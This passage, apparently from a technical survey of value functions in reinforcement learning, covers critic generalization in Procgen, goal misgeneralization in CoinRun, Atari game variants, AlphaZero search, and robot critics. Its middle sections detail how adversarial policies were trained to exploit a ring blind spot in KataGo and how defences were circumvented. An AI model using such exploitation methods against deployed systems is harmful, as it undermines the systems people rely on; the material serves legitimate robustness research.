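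Raileanu and Fergus also trained six PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels and compared their value loss, the critic's average squared error in training. The agents with the highest loss did best on new levels. The number of levels could explain both results, because a larger set is harder to memorize and also produces a more general policy, so this comparison doesn't show that inaccurate critics help generalization. DAAC is better evidence on that question because it changes the network and keeps the levels the same, and it combined an accurate critic with good scores on new levels.

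"Accurate" here refers to the training levels. DAAC's value estimates still rose in a straight line through the Ninja level, so its critic had apparently memorized the level too. Because the policy doesn't use the critic during play, DAAC can keep a fragile value function from harming the policy, but it doesn't make the value function robust.

### What the critic still influences

PPG separates the networks only part of the time. *Syllabus* (2024) describes a policy network with an extra value output, which is periodically trained to copy the separate value network. This gives the policy access to features that are useful to the value network. PPG was designed to speed up learning and was originally tested only on the distribution of levels used in training, but the table shows that it also helps on new levels.

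*Syllabus* also tested PPG with prioritized level replay, which chooses the levels an agent should practise next using scores that depend on the agent's value estimates. This kind of selection had helped PPO. With PPG's default settings, it did worse than choosing levels at random, and with three times as much value training it only matched random choice. Inaccurate value estimates may have caused the wrong levels to be chosen, but in that case the extra value training should have made the method better than random choice, and it did not.

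Even without such selection, the critic can influence what the agent experiences. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that separate networks specialize in different information, and that the policy (the "actor") benefits from training that favours features common to all levels. It also found that the critic steers policy updates toward collecting data that helps the critic learn. The policy therefore still depends on the critic, even though separate networks keep the critic's features from reaching it. The study covered only on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's own experience.

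Policies and value functions still commonly share features, and the harm from sharing depends on how much weight each task gets in training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, too much weight on the value task can produce features that predict returns well but are poor for choosing actions. Too little can make the critic so inaccurate that training becomes unstable.

### The coin at the end of the level

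An agent can also play new levels skilfully but go to the wrong place, because it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character starts at the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10 points, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained with PPO on 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that 10,000 were enough to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the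 character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin can still pick it up, because the coin often lies on its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental pickups by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than they calculated for an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence.

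Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. One reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the experiments, put the reduction at about two thirds. The reader also noticed that the agent died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with randomly placed coins grew.

The size of the effect is surprising because the extra reward at stake is so small. If an agent that always runs right gets 59% of the moved coins, then moving 2% of them costs it only

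0.02 × 0.41 × 10 ≈ 0.08

points per level, out of a possible 10. Anyone watching the average training score would hardly notice. But in those few levels, running right and fetching the coin finally lead to different rewards.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to go after coins everywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success with an agent that had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

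Another of their games shows how a correct value can become outdated. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest brings a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. A value function that learned to rate every key highly in training would be accurate there but wrong on the test levels. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun, so we don't know whether its estimates were wrong in this game.

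### The critic in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent's policy and critic shared most of their network but had separate outputs. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference in any part of a level.

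This is a serious error by the definition of a value function. Once the agent has run past the coin and will not turn back, it can expect no reward, so the correct value is 0. The critic's estimate should fall as the agent leaves the coin behind, but it was highest near the end. The critic is therefore inaccurate under distribution shift, even when judged against the agent's own misguided policy.

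In place of the coin, however, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues showed this by letting the character pass through the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training, and then dropped. An agent that followed these estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

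Evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret. jbkjr and Langosco used a tool that highlights the parts of an image that raise the critic's estimate. It highlighted the coin on ordinary levels but generally not on levels where the coin had been moved. Jacob Hilton, one of Procgen's creators, pointed out that the network came from an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics, so the test images differed from its training images in more than the coin's position. The comparison of 950 images and the test with the permeable wall are more convincing because they measure the critic's output directly.

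### Whether a better critic would have helped

In the original training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level. A critic that values the coin and one that values reaching the end would therefore predict the same return in every training state, and both predictions would match the observed returns. More data of the same kind, or a lower value loss, could not have distinguished the two critics. The network learns whichever one its architecture and training method make easier to learn.

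Suppose the critic had learned to value the coin wherever it lies, but the policy had still trained only on levels with the coin at the end. On those levels, the better critic would give the same value estimates as the faulty one, so the advantages and policy updates would also be the same. With separate networks for the policy and critic and the same random choices, training would produce exactly the same policy, which would still run past a moved coin. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the true value function.

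The better critic could still have made a difference in three ways. If it shared a network with the policy, it might have encouraged features that represent the coin separately from the wall, which the policy could then use. It would also matter to an agent that picks its actions by value, as Q-learning agents and search programs do. And it could teach the policy in new levels, even without any reward. Say that an agent is about to run past a coin, that the critic's estimate is 9, and that it falls to 0 once the coin is behind. With the discount of 0.999 used in these experiments, the error for that step is

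δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0 − 9 = −9

so an update would strongly discourage running past. This resembles Sutskever's young driver, who learns on the road without an outside score. A critic like the one in the experiment would instead reward the agent for approaching the wall.

The 2023 replication shows that an agent can learn something useful from new levels without a reward. Its second agent, ACE, trained on the usual levels and then on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward on the latter. ACE went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Choosing the coin over the wall still required an assumption about which goal was intended, because the rewards it had received were consistent with both goals.

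### Simplified Atari games

Levels with a moved coin could be harder than the originals, in which case a lower score would be weak evidence about what an agent had learned. To avoid this problem, researchers have tested agents on easier versions of games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, made by editing the game's memory while it runs. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents learn to track the paddle instead of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to more than 200 variations and compared the agents with people.

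The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and did not learn during the tests. The study's final data cover 128 people, each of whom played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The table gives scores before and after the change. IMPALA, like PPO, trains a policy using a critic.

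| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no dangerous monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player's figure coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
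| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, though by much less than the agents' scores. IMPALA held up best among the agents that play from pixels, but its performance dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, IMPALA's score rose from 33 to 35 when all the cars stopped, while PPO's fell from 31 to 8.

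Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Recolouring barely affected these agents. One type, which represents its policy as decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the rules or to how objects move still caused large drops in performance, so misreading the image explains only part of the failure.

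The comparison somewhat favors people. They always played the changed version last and were still beginners, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also adapt during the 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed, and they knew from everyday life what a road or a ladder is for. Even after the change, the agents sometimes scored higher than people, as IMPALA did in Pong. None of this explains why an agent that can cross a busy road fails to cross an empty one. The most natural explanation is that its policy relied on cues that the change removed.

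DQN's collapse in Kangaroo also means that its Q-values were wrong in at least some of the new situations. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and its Q-values are correct for its own policy in every state, then it is playing as well as possible. The scores don't show where DQN's Q-values were wrong or by how much.

The same reasoning does not apply to PPO and IMPALA, whose critics play no part in choosing actions during a test. PPO scored 0 in the safe version of Kangaroo, but its critic may have either kept predicting thousands of points or correctly predicted zero. Blüml and colleagues compared scores, not value estimates. Finding out would require recording the critic's estimates in the changed games and comparing them with the returns that follow, as van Hasselt's team did for DQN in the original games.

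## Go programs and Atari agents facing adversaries

An opponent trained against one fixed agent is a harder test than those edited Atari games, which were not designed to beat any particular agent. The opponent learns to steer the game toward states where that agent makes mistakes. The best-studied targets are Go programs, whose value networks help choose every move.

### How the network and the search work together

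AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, has one neural network with two outputs. For a position s, the policy output gives each legal move a probability P(s, a), and the value output v(s) estimates how the game will end. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the procedure. Each pass starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest

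Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in the position, and Q(s, a) is the average value estimate for the positions searched after the move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

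Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 passes, trying move A 90 times and move B 10 times. A has an average of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.8, while B has an average of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.2. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.8 × 10/91 = 0.69 and 0.55 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.73, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average. At the end, the program favours the move with the most visits.

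AlphaZero learns from games against itself. Training moves the policy output toward the search's visit counts and the value output toward the final result z by reducing

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log P(s, a)

where π(a) is based on the share of visits that went to move a. (A further term penalizes large weights.) Since the value target is the real result of the game, this is Monte Carlo learning, and the bootstrapping errors of Q-learning agents don't arise.

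Search makes up for some errors in the value output. If the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 positions is off by about 0.02. But if every estimate is also 0.3 too high for the same reason, the average stays about 0.3 too high. More search removes this shared error only when it reaches positions where the error disappears, such as after a capture or at the end of the game.

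### Policy and value outputs that disagree

Nothing in the training loss makes the policy and value outputs agree. Grupen and colleagues looked for contradictions in tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four, games small enough for a computer to work out the true value of the positions they tested. Their tic-tac-toe program played perfectly because its search kept errors in the value output from affecting its moves. When they checked every legal position, they found that the value output sometimes predicted a loss with high confidence in a won position. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the policy output picked the winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

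To measure the disagreement, the team turned the value output into a second policy, π_v, which looks one move ahead and gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of the position it leads to. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies:

D = Σₐ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_v(a))

If the normal policy gives all its probability to one move, a divergence of 1.41 means that the value-based policy, π_v, gives that move only 24%. But the divergence can be above zero even when all the values are perfect. Values lie between −1 and 1, so if one move wins and four lose, π_v gives the winning move just 65%, and a normal policy that always plays that move has a divergence of 0.43. This may partly explain why a version trained from random starting positions showed more disagreement than ordinary AlphaZero, although it had almost no large value errors.

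The remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program sometimes picks its moves with π_v, so that its games also depend on the value output. It also rotates or mirrors each position, or swaps the players' pieces, and trains on the version whose value estimate differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, these changes cut the share of positions with very large errors by a factor of 6.9, to 0.6%.

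For the larger games, the team made AlphaZero play its lowest-rated moves so that it reached positions it had rarely explored, then collected endgame positions with a squared error above 1, out of a maximum of 4. In 10,241 such positions from 4×4 tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS lowered the average error from 2.63 to 1.20 and the divergence from 1.41 to 0.33. In 52,768 positions from Connect Four, the error fell from 2.36 to 1.29. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of VISA-VIS, because the team chose positions that AlphaZero had misjudged. Grupen and colleagues suspect that such mistakes explain why simple tricks can beat strong Go programs, but they did not test VISA-VIS against an opponent trained to exploit it.

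### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks solely to beat it. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. As its win rate rose, it moved from early, weak versions of KataGo to stronger ones, and later to ones with more search.

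When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The attacker's network predicted the final scores of these games almost exactly, so neural networks can judge such positions correctly if they have trained on them.

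A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The team then trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computing power as it took to train KataGo. A visit is one pass of the search, and a few thousand visits per move are enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
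| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and a novice on the team beat it.

The attacker wins by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called liberties. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring with moves that people find easily, such as capturing the stones inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

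KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information about liberties along connected stones and, when the stones form a ring, doesn't detect that the information has returned to where it started. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to break the ring without changing who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, and the difference inside the network was concentrated in a few channels of one late layer. This confirms that the ring causes the error, though it doesn't prove that the network double-counts liberties.

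In games it lost to the attacker, KataGo greatly overestimated its chance of winning. Its estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo can no longer save the game. In some games, KataGo's estimate swung wildly before settling on defeat, while the attacker's changed slowly.

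Because the positions before the capture share the error, search helps only if it reaches far enough ahead. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker had also trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits and had apparently learned to set deeper traps. In the attacker's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 when KataGo used less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

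Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The team's Go expert learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server.

### Defences that attackers learn to get around

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with threatened rings. Within months, the original attacker lost all 400 test games against a new version that used a moderate amount of search. After more training, however, the attacker won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits.

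*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The last column of the table gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's.

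| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

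In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table use rings that differ in size, location or the stones inside. People find these ring variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not transfer its defence from one variant to another.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the earlier attackers in most games, and the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The defences also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, as the original version won 66% of its games against the defended one. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, which limited how many variants the defence could cover.

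The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the blind spot. The high compute share in that row reflects the transformer program's short training. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent with the same blind spot may never attempt the capture that would expose it, so the value output can fit the results of its training games and still be badly wrong against other opponents. Architecture may still matter somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024), which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, reports a significant reduction in the attacker's average success rate from 70.44%, though Tseng and colleagues note that this design remains vulnerable to some ring positions.

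### What robust training does to an Atari agent's values

Wu's defence gives the value network correct results for positions it used to misjudge, so it should improve the estimates there. Most robust training for Atari agents instead tries to keep the agent's choice of action the same when someone slightly alters the pixels. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this training damages the agent's value estimates for the actions it does not choose.

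A standard version of the method adds a penalty to the Q-learning loss. If a* is the action with the highest Q in state s, the penalty for that state is

max over ŝ near s and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)]

where ŝ is any version of the screen within a small distance ε of the original. The network can lower the penalty by widening the gap between the best action and its strongest rival. Nothing in the penalty rewards correct values.

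Korkmaz proves that accuracy and this kind of robustness can conflict, using an example with two states a distance of 1 apart and a permitted distance of ε = 0.1. The two actions are worth 0.01 and 0 in the first state, and 0.8 and 1 in the second. If Q is linear and correct in both states, the best action changes just 0.048 of the way from the first to the second. Korkmaz points out that raising the first state's values to 0.8 and 0.7 fixes this, but makes the best action's value there 80 times too high. A much smaller change would also work. Lowering the second action's value in the first state from 0 to −0.02, and leaving the first action's value correct, moves the point where the best action changes to 0.13, outside the permitted distance. The example therefore requires some inaccuracy, but not overestimation.

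Another theorem shows that the penalty can give a wrong ranking of actions a better score than the right one. Suppose three actions have true values of 1, 0.1 and 0.095. In Korkmaz's construction, again with ε = 0.1, changing the estimates to 1.04, 0.096 and 0.099 lowers the penalty by about 0.036 per state and raises the ordinary squared error by only about 0.001. The new estimates overvalue the best action and reverse the order of the other two.

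To test this in practice, Korkmaz compared ordinary Double DQN agents with robustly trained ones in three Atari games. In one test, the agent had to take its second-ranked action in a randomly chosen fraction of states. In another, it had to take its lowest-ranked action instead. If the Q-values rank the actions correctly, taking the lowest-ranked action should reduce performance more than taking the second-ranked one. The table shows the loss in performance, averaged over all fractions from none to all of the states. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means a drop to the game's minimum score.

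| Game | Ordinary agent, second action | Ordinary agent, lowest action | Robust agent, second action | Robust agent, lowest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Freeway | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

In all three games, the robust agents lost more by taking the action they ranked second than by taking the one they ranked worst. The ordinary agents ranked these actions correctly, though only barely in Freeway. The robust agents also gave their best actions higher Q-values than the ordinary agents did while earning similar scores, so their values were inflated.

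The test is imperfect because a Q-value describes one unusual action followed by normal play, whereas an agent that must deviate in half of all states never returns to normal play for long. Comparing the two kinds of agent is therefore risky, since one kind may recover less well from interruptions. The reversed order within the robust agents is harder to dismiss.

It is less certain how far the result extends. The theorems show only that such cases exist, in small problems with linear value functions. The experiments cover three games and three training methods, all designed to make agents resist small changes to the image, so they provide little evidence about training against an opponent, as in Go. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) had earlier found that robustly trained Atari agents remained sensitive to certain image changes, and that this sensitivity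 varied more over time than in ordinary agents. Robust training may therefore not fully provide even the stability it is meant to provide.

An agent that always takes its top-ranked action can play well even if its values for the other actions are wrong. The errors matter when the top-ranked action is unavailable, or when another system uses the Q-values to compare alternatives.

### Average strength and the worst case

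KataGo's defenders can fairly reply that it is still superhuman. It beats the best human players in ordinary games, where dangerous rings are very rare, and the programs that beat it lose to beginners. People also still use it as a standard. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a game, and finds that the measure hardly changes between 20 and 200 visits. This stability is reassuring for the ordinary self-play games in the test, but it would not reveal an error that all the positions share, since such an error is also stable under more search.

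This reply concerns average performance against the opponents that KataGo normally meets. Tseng and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a program human-robust if no opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. Every defended program failed this test. They also measure how much computing power an attacker needs for training, and how quickly extra search removes a weakness. The defences partly succeeded on these two measures, particularly against the new attacker, whose wins nearly disappeared with more search.

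The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises the question of whether KataGo has one or two bugs that further training could remove, or so many errors that attackers will always find another. The evidence so far falls between the two. Most successful attacks exploit the same basic weakness, which looks like a single bug, but years of training against it have not removed it, and the gift attack exploits an unrelated weakness.

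Both sides can be right about KataGo because they weight positions differently. If one ordinary game in 10,000 contained a dangerous ring and KataGo lost every such game, its average win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who knows about this weakness can try to build a ring in every game. An agent's own planner might also find such errors if it searches for whatever scores highest.

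## Robots and goal-reaching agents outside their training data

A new tablecloth or a cup in an unusual place can take a robot outside its training data, even though robots at work rarely face an opponent that steers them toward their mistakes.

### How a critic improves a robot model

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers pretrain it on images, text and robot recordings, then train it to imitate human demonstrations of a task. Imitation leaves the robot poorly prepared for situations the demonstrators never encountered, such as a half-dropped towel. In reinforcement learning, the robot practises the task itself, and a critic lets training favour the movements that made success more likely, even if the attempt failed.

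The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a value function in this way for its 2025 model, π*0.6. As Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *WCM*, the company's method, RECAP, estimates the advantage of each recorded movement as

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + γᴺ · V(N steps later) − V(now)

and labels the movement as good if A exceeds a threshold. The policy learns to imitate recorded movements together with their labels, and when the robot works, the policy receives the "good" label.

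Fei and colleagues also measured the gain from RECAP on a real robot arm, starting from π0.5, an earlier model from the same company. Over seven tasks, imitation alone succeeded in 152 of 350 attempts (43%) and RECAP in 220 (63%). The largest gain was in cleaning a stovetop, where successes rose from 4 to 27 out of 50. But the RECAP robots had also practised for eight rounds, with people correcting their failed attempts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the value function.

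### Setting every value to zero

To study the critic's effect, Fei and colleagues trained robot models in simulation with Flow-SDE, a variant of PPO for policies that build each movement by gradually removing noise. As training continued, performance in changed conditions (new objects, backgrounds or positions) first rose and then fell. They suspected that the critic was overfitting, so they ran the same method with the value fixed at 0 for every observation. When the two versions performed comparably in familiar conditions, the one with the fixed value did better in changed conditions.

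Few experiments intervene on a critic this directly. The evidence from Procgen came from changing the network's design or comparing agents trained on different numbers of levels. Here, only the value estimates changed, while the robot model, tasks and rewards stayed the same. The learned estimates, or the way training used them, apparently hurt performance under distribution shift.

It is harder to say what that was. With V = 0 everywhere, the advantage in PPO reduces to

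Âₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γλ·rₜ₊₂ + (γλ)²·rₜ₊₃ + …

The only reward in these tasks is a 1 for success. If the value is fixed at zero and γλ is 0.95, the last movement before success gets an advantage of 1, a movement 20 steps earlier gets 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, and every movement in a failed attempt gets 0. Fixing the value at zero removes the critic's errors, but it also shifts credit toward the end of the attempt and, before any rescaling, stops failed attempts from making any movement less likely. It would also end any influence the critic had on features it shared with the policy. The experiment does not separate these effects from the removal of the critic's errors.

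It also does not show that robots do better without critics. On the same benchmark, Fei and colleagues list results for OpenVLA-OFT, another robot model, trained either with PPO, which uses a critic, or with GRPO, which instead compares several attempts at a task. In changed conditions, PPO reached 77.1% and GRPO 60.6%. PPO's lead was smaller in familiar conditions, at 97.7% to 94.1%.

### A critic that predicts the next moment

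The standard critic in these experiments sees one camera frame at a time. A single frame can't show whether a gripper is closing or opening, so two situations with different values may look the same. Fei and colleagues' World Critic Model, or WCM, takes in the last few frames and has two outputs. One estimates the value, and the other predicts the network's own internal representation of the next frame, given the robot's movement. Training reduces

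(V − G)² + w · (prediction error)²

where G is the observed return and w sets how much the prediction counts. The value target is one number per moment, which a large network can fit by memorizing scenes. Predicting the next frame requires the network to represent how things move.

The table shows success rates in percent on simulated pick-and-place tasks. The standard critic comes from Flow-SDE for the first two models and from PPO for OpenVLA-OFT.

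| Robot model | Critic | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Standard | 78.8 | 39.3 |
| π0 | WCM | 84.4 | 51.5 |
| π0.5 | Standard | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| π0.5 | WCM | 91.9 | 64.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Standard | 97.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | WCM | 99.0 | 77.9 |

With π0.5, the new critic added 1 point in familiar conditions and 15 in changed ones, so a critic can greatly affect generalization while barely affecting training performance. With OpenVLA-OFT, it added less than a point in changed conditions, about the size of the variation between evaluation runs, so the standard critic's flaws evidently harm some robot models more than others.

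A critic that received the extra frames but did not have to predict the next one still performed poorly, so the extra frames do not explain the gains. Varying w moved the success rate by 10.6 points in changed conditions but by only 2.7 points in familiar ones. With WCM, performance in changed conditions did not fall during the first 500 training steps, though Fei and colleagues don't claim that it never would.

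They also mapped the critics' estimates at 1,000 positions within the robot's reach, in scenes that differed from training. The standard critic distinguished good positions from bad ones less clearly than before and gave extremely high or low values at a few points. WCM had fewer such outliers. This is suggestive, but they did not compare the estimates with the returns the robot then collected, so we don't know which critic was more accurate.

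On the real arm, replacing RECAP's critic with WCM raised the total from 220 to 255 successes out of 350. In a similar comparison using OpenVLA-OFT and a different training method, the total rose from 167 to 199. WCM had more successes in all 14 combinations of task and model, sometimes by only one or two. Fei and colleagues noticed that robots trained with a single-frame critic tended to press the gripper into the table when folding cloth. They think the critic had learned to assign high values to low gripper positions because successful grasps also happen at table height. WCM's estimates dropped when the gripper hit the table.

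### Policies that exploit an image-based critic

A policy that is better at finding high-scoring movements needs a more accurate critic. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that refine random noise into a movement over several steps. For each stored situation, OGPO generates a group of candidate movements, which takes computation but no robot time. It then scores them with a critic and shifts the policy toward those that score above the group's average. Because the critic learns from a replay buffer, OGPO reached its final success rates on two simulated tasks about ten times faster than a method that relies on fresh attempts.

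Patil and colleagues found that the basic version over-exploits its critic. The tasks give a reward of −1 for every step until the task is done, and the policies quickly learned to hurry, while their success rates stalled or oscillated. Hurrying alone doesn't prove the critic was wrong. With a discount of 0.99, a success after 100 steps is worth −63 and one after 80 steps −55. If an unfinished task counts as −100, a perfect critic would still rate an 80-step approach higher than a 100-step approach that always succeeded, as long as the faster one succeeded more than about 82% of the time.

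Another experiment points more clearly to the critic. The robot had to fit a square part onto a peg, and Patil and colleagues varied the inputs to the policy and the critic. Each received either exact positions or features that a frozen network from π0.5 had extracted from camera images.

| Policy sees | Critic sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | Exact positions | Learns |
| Images | Exact positions | Learns |
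| Images | Images | Fails to improve |
| Exact positions | Images | Collapses |

In this setup, images were good enough for choosing movements but not for estimating their value. Patil and colleagues suspect that image-based critics are less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. The experiment covers one task and one frozen image network, and that network may have left out details the critic needed.

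One remedy is to make the policy also imitate its own successful attempts. That was enough when the critic received exact positions, but not when it received images. With images, it helped to train several critics side by side and use their estimates cautiously. Each critic estimates a movement's advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than average. If the advantages are all positive or all negative, the policy learns from the one closest to zero. If their signs differ, it ignores the movement. For example, advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 become 0.2, while 0.5, −0.1 and 0.9 become 0.

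This rule also improved the critics. Patil and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with actual returns early, midway and late in training. With the basic version, the estimates swung between too high and too low, while with the cautious rule they settled near the actual returns. The rule changes only the policy's updates, so values are apparently easier to learn when the policy exploits its critic less. However, agreement among the critics doesn't protect against an error they all share, as with the networks in Double DQN.

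### Values that leak through maze walls

OGPO's robots could try a movement that a critic had overrated and find out that it failed. An offline agent learns from fixed recordings, so it can't test its estimates this way. It has to rely on the network's generalization, and the network may treat states as similar when they aren't.

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) shows this in simulated mazes. The agent receives a goal along with its state, so its value function V(s, g) estimates how well it can get from s to g. Suppose two points lie on either side of a wall, one step apart in a straight line but 30 steps apart by the open route. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the correct value is −30. A plain network receives two nearby pairs of coordinates as input and may output a value close to −1. In the paper's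 value maps, high values appear to extend through the walls around the goal.

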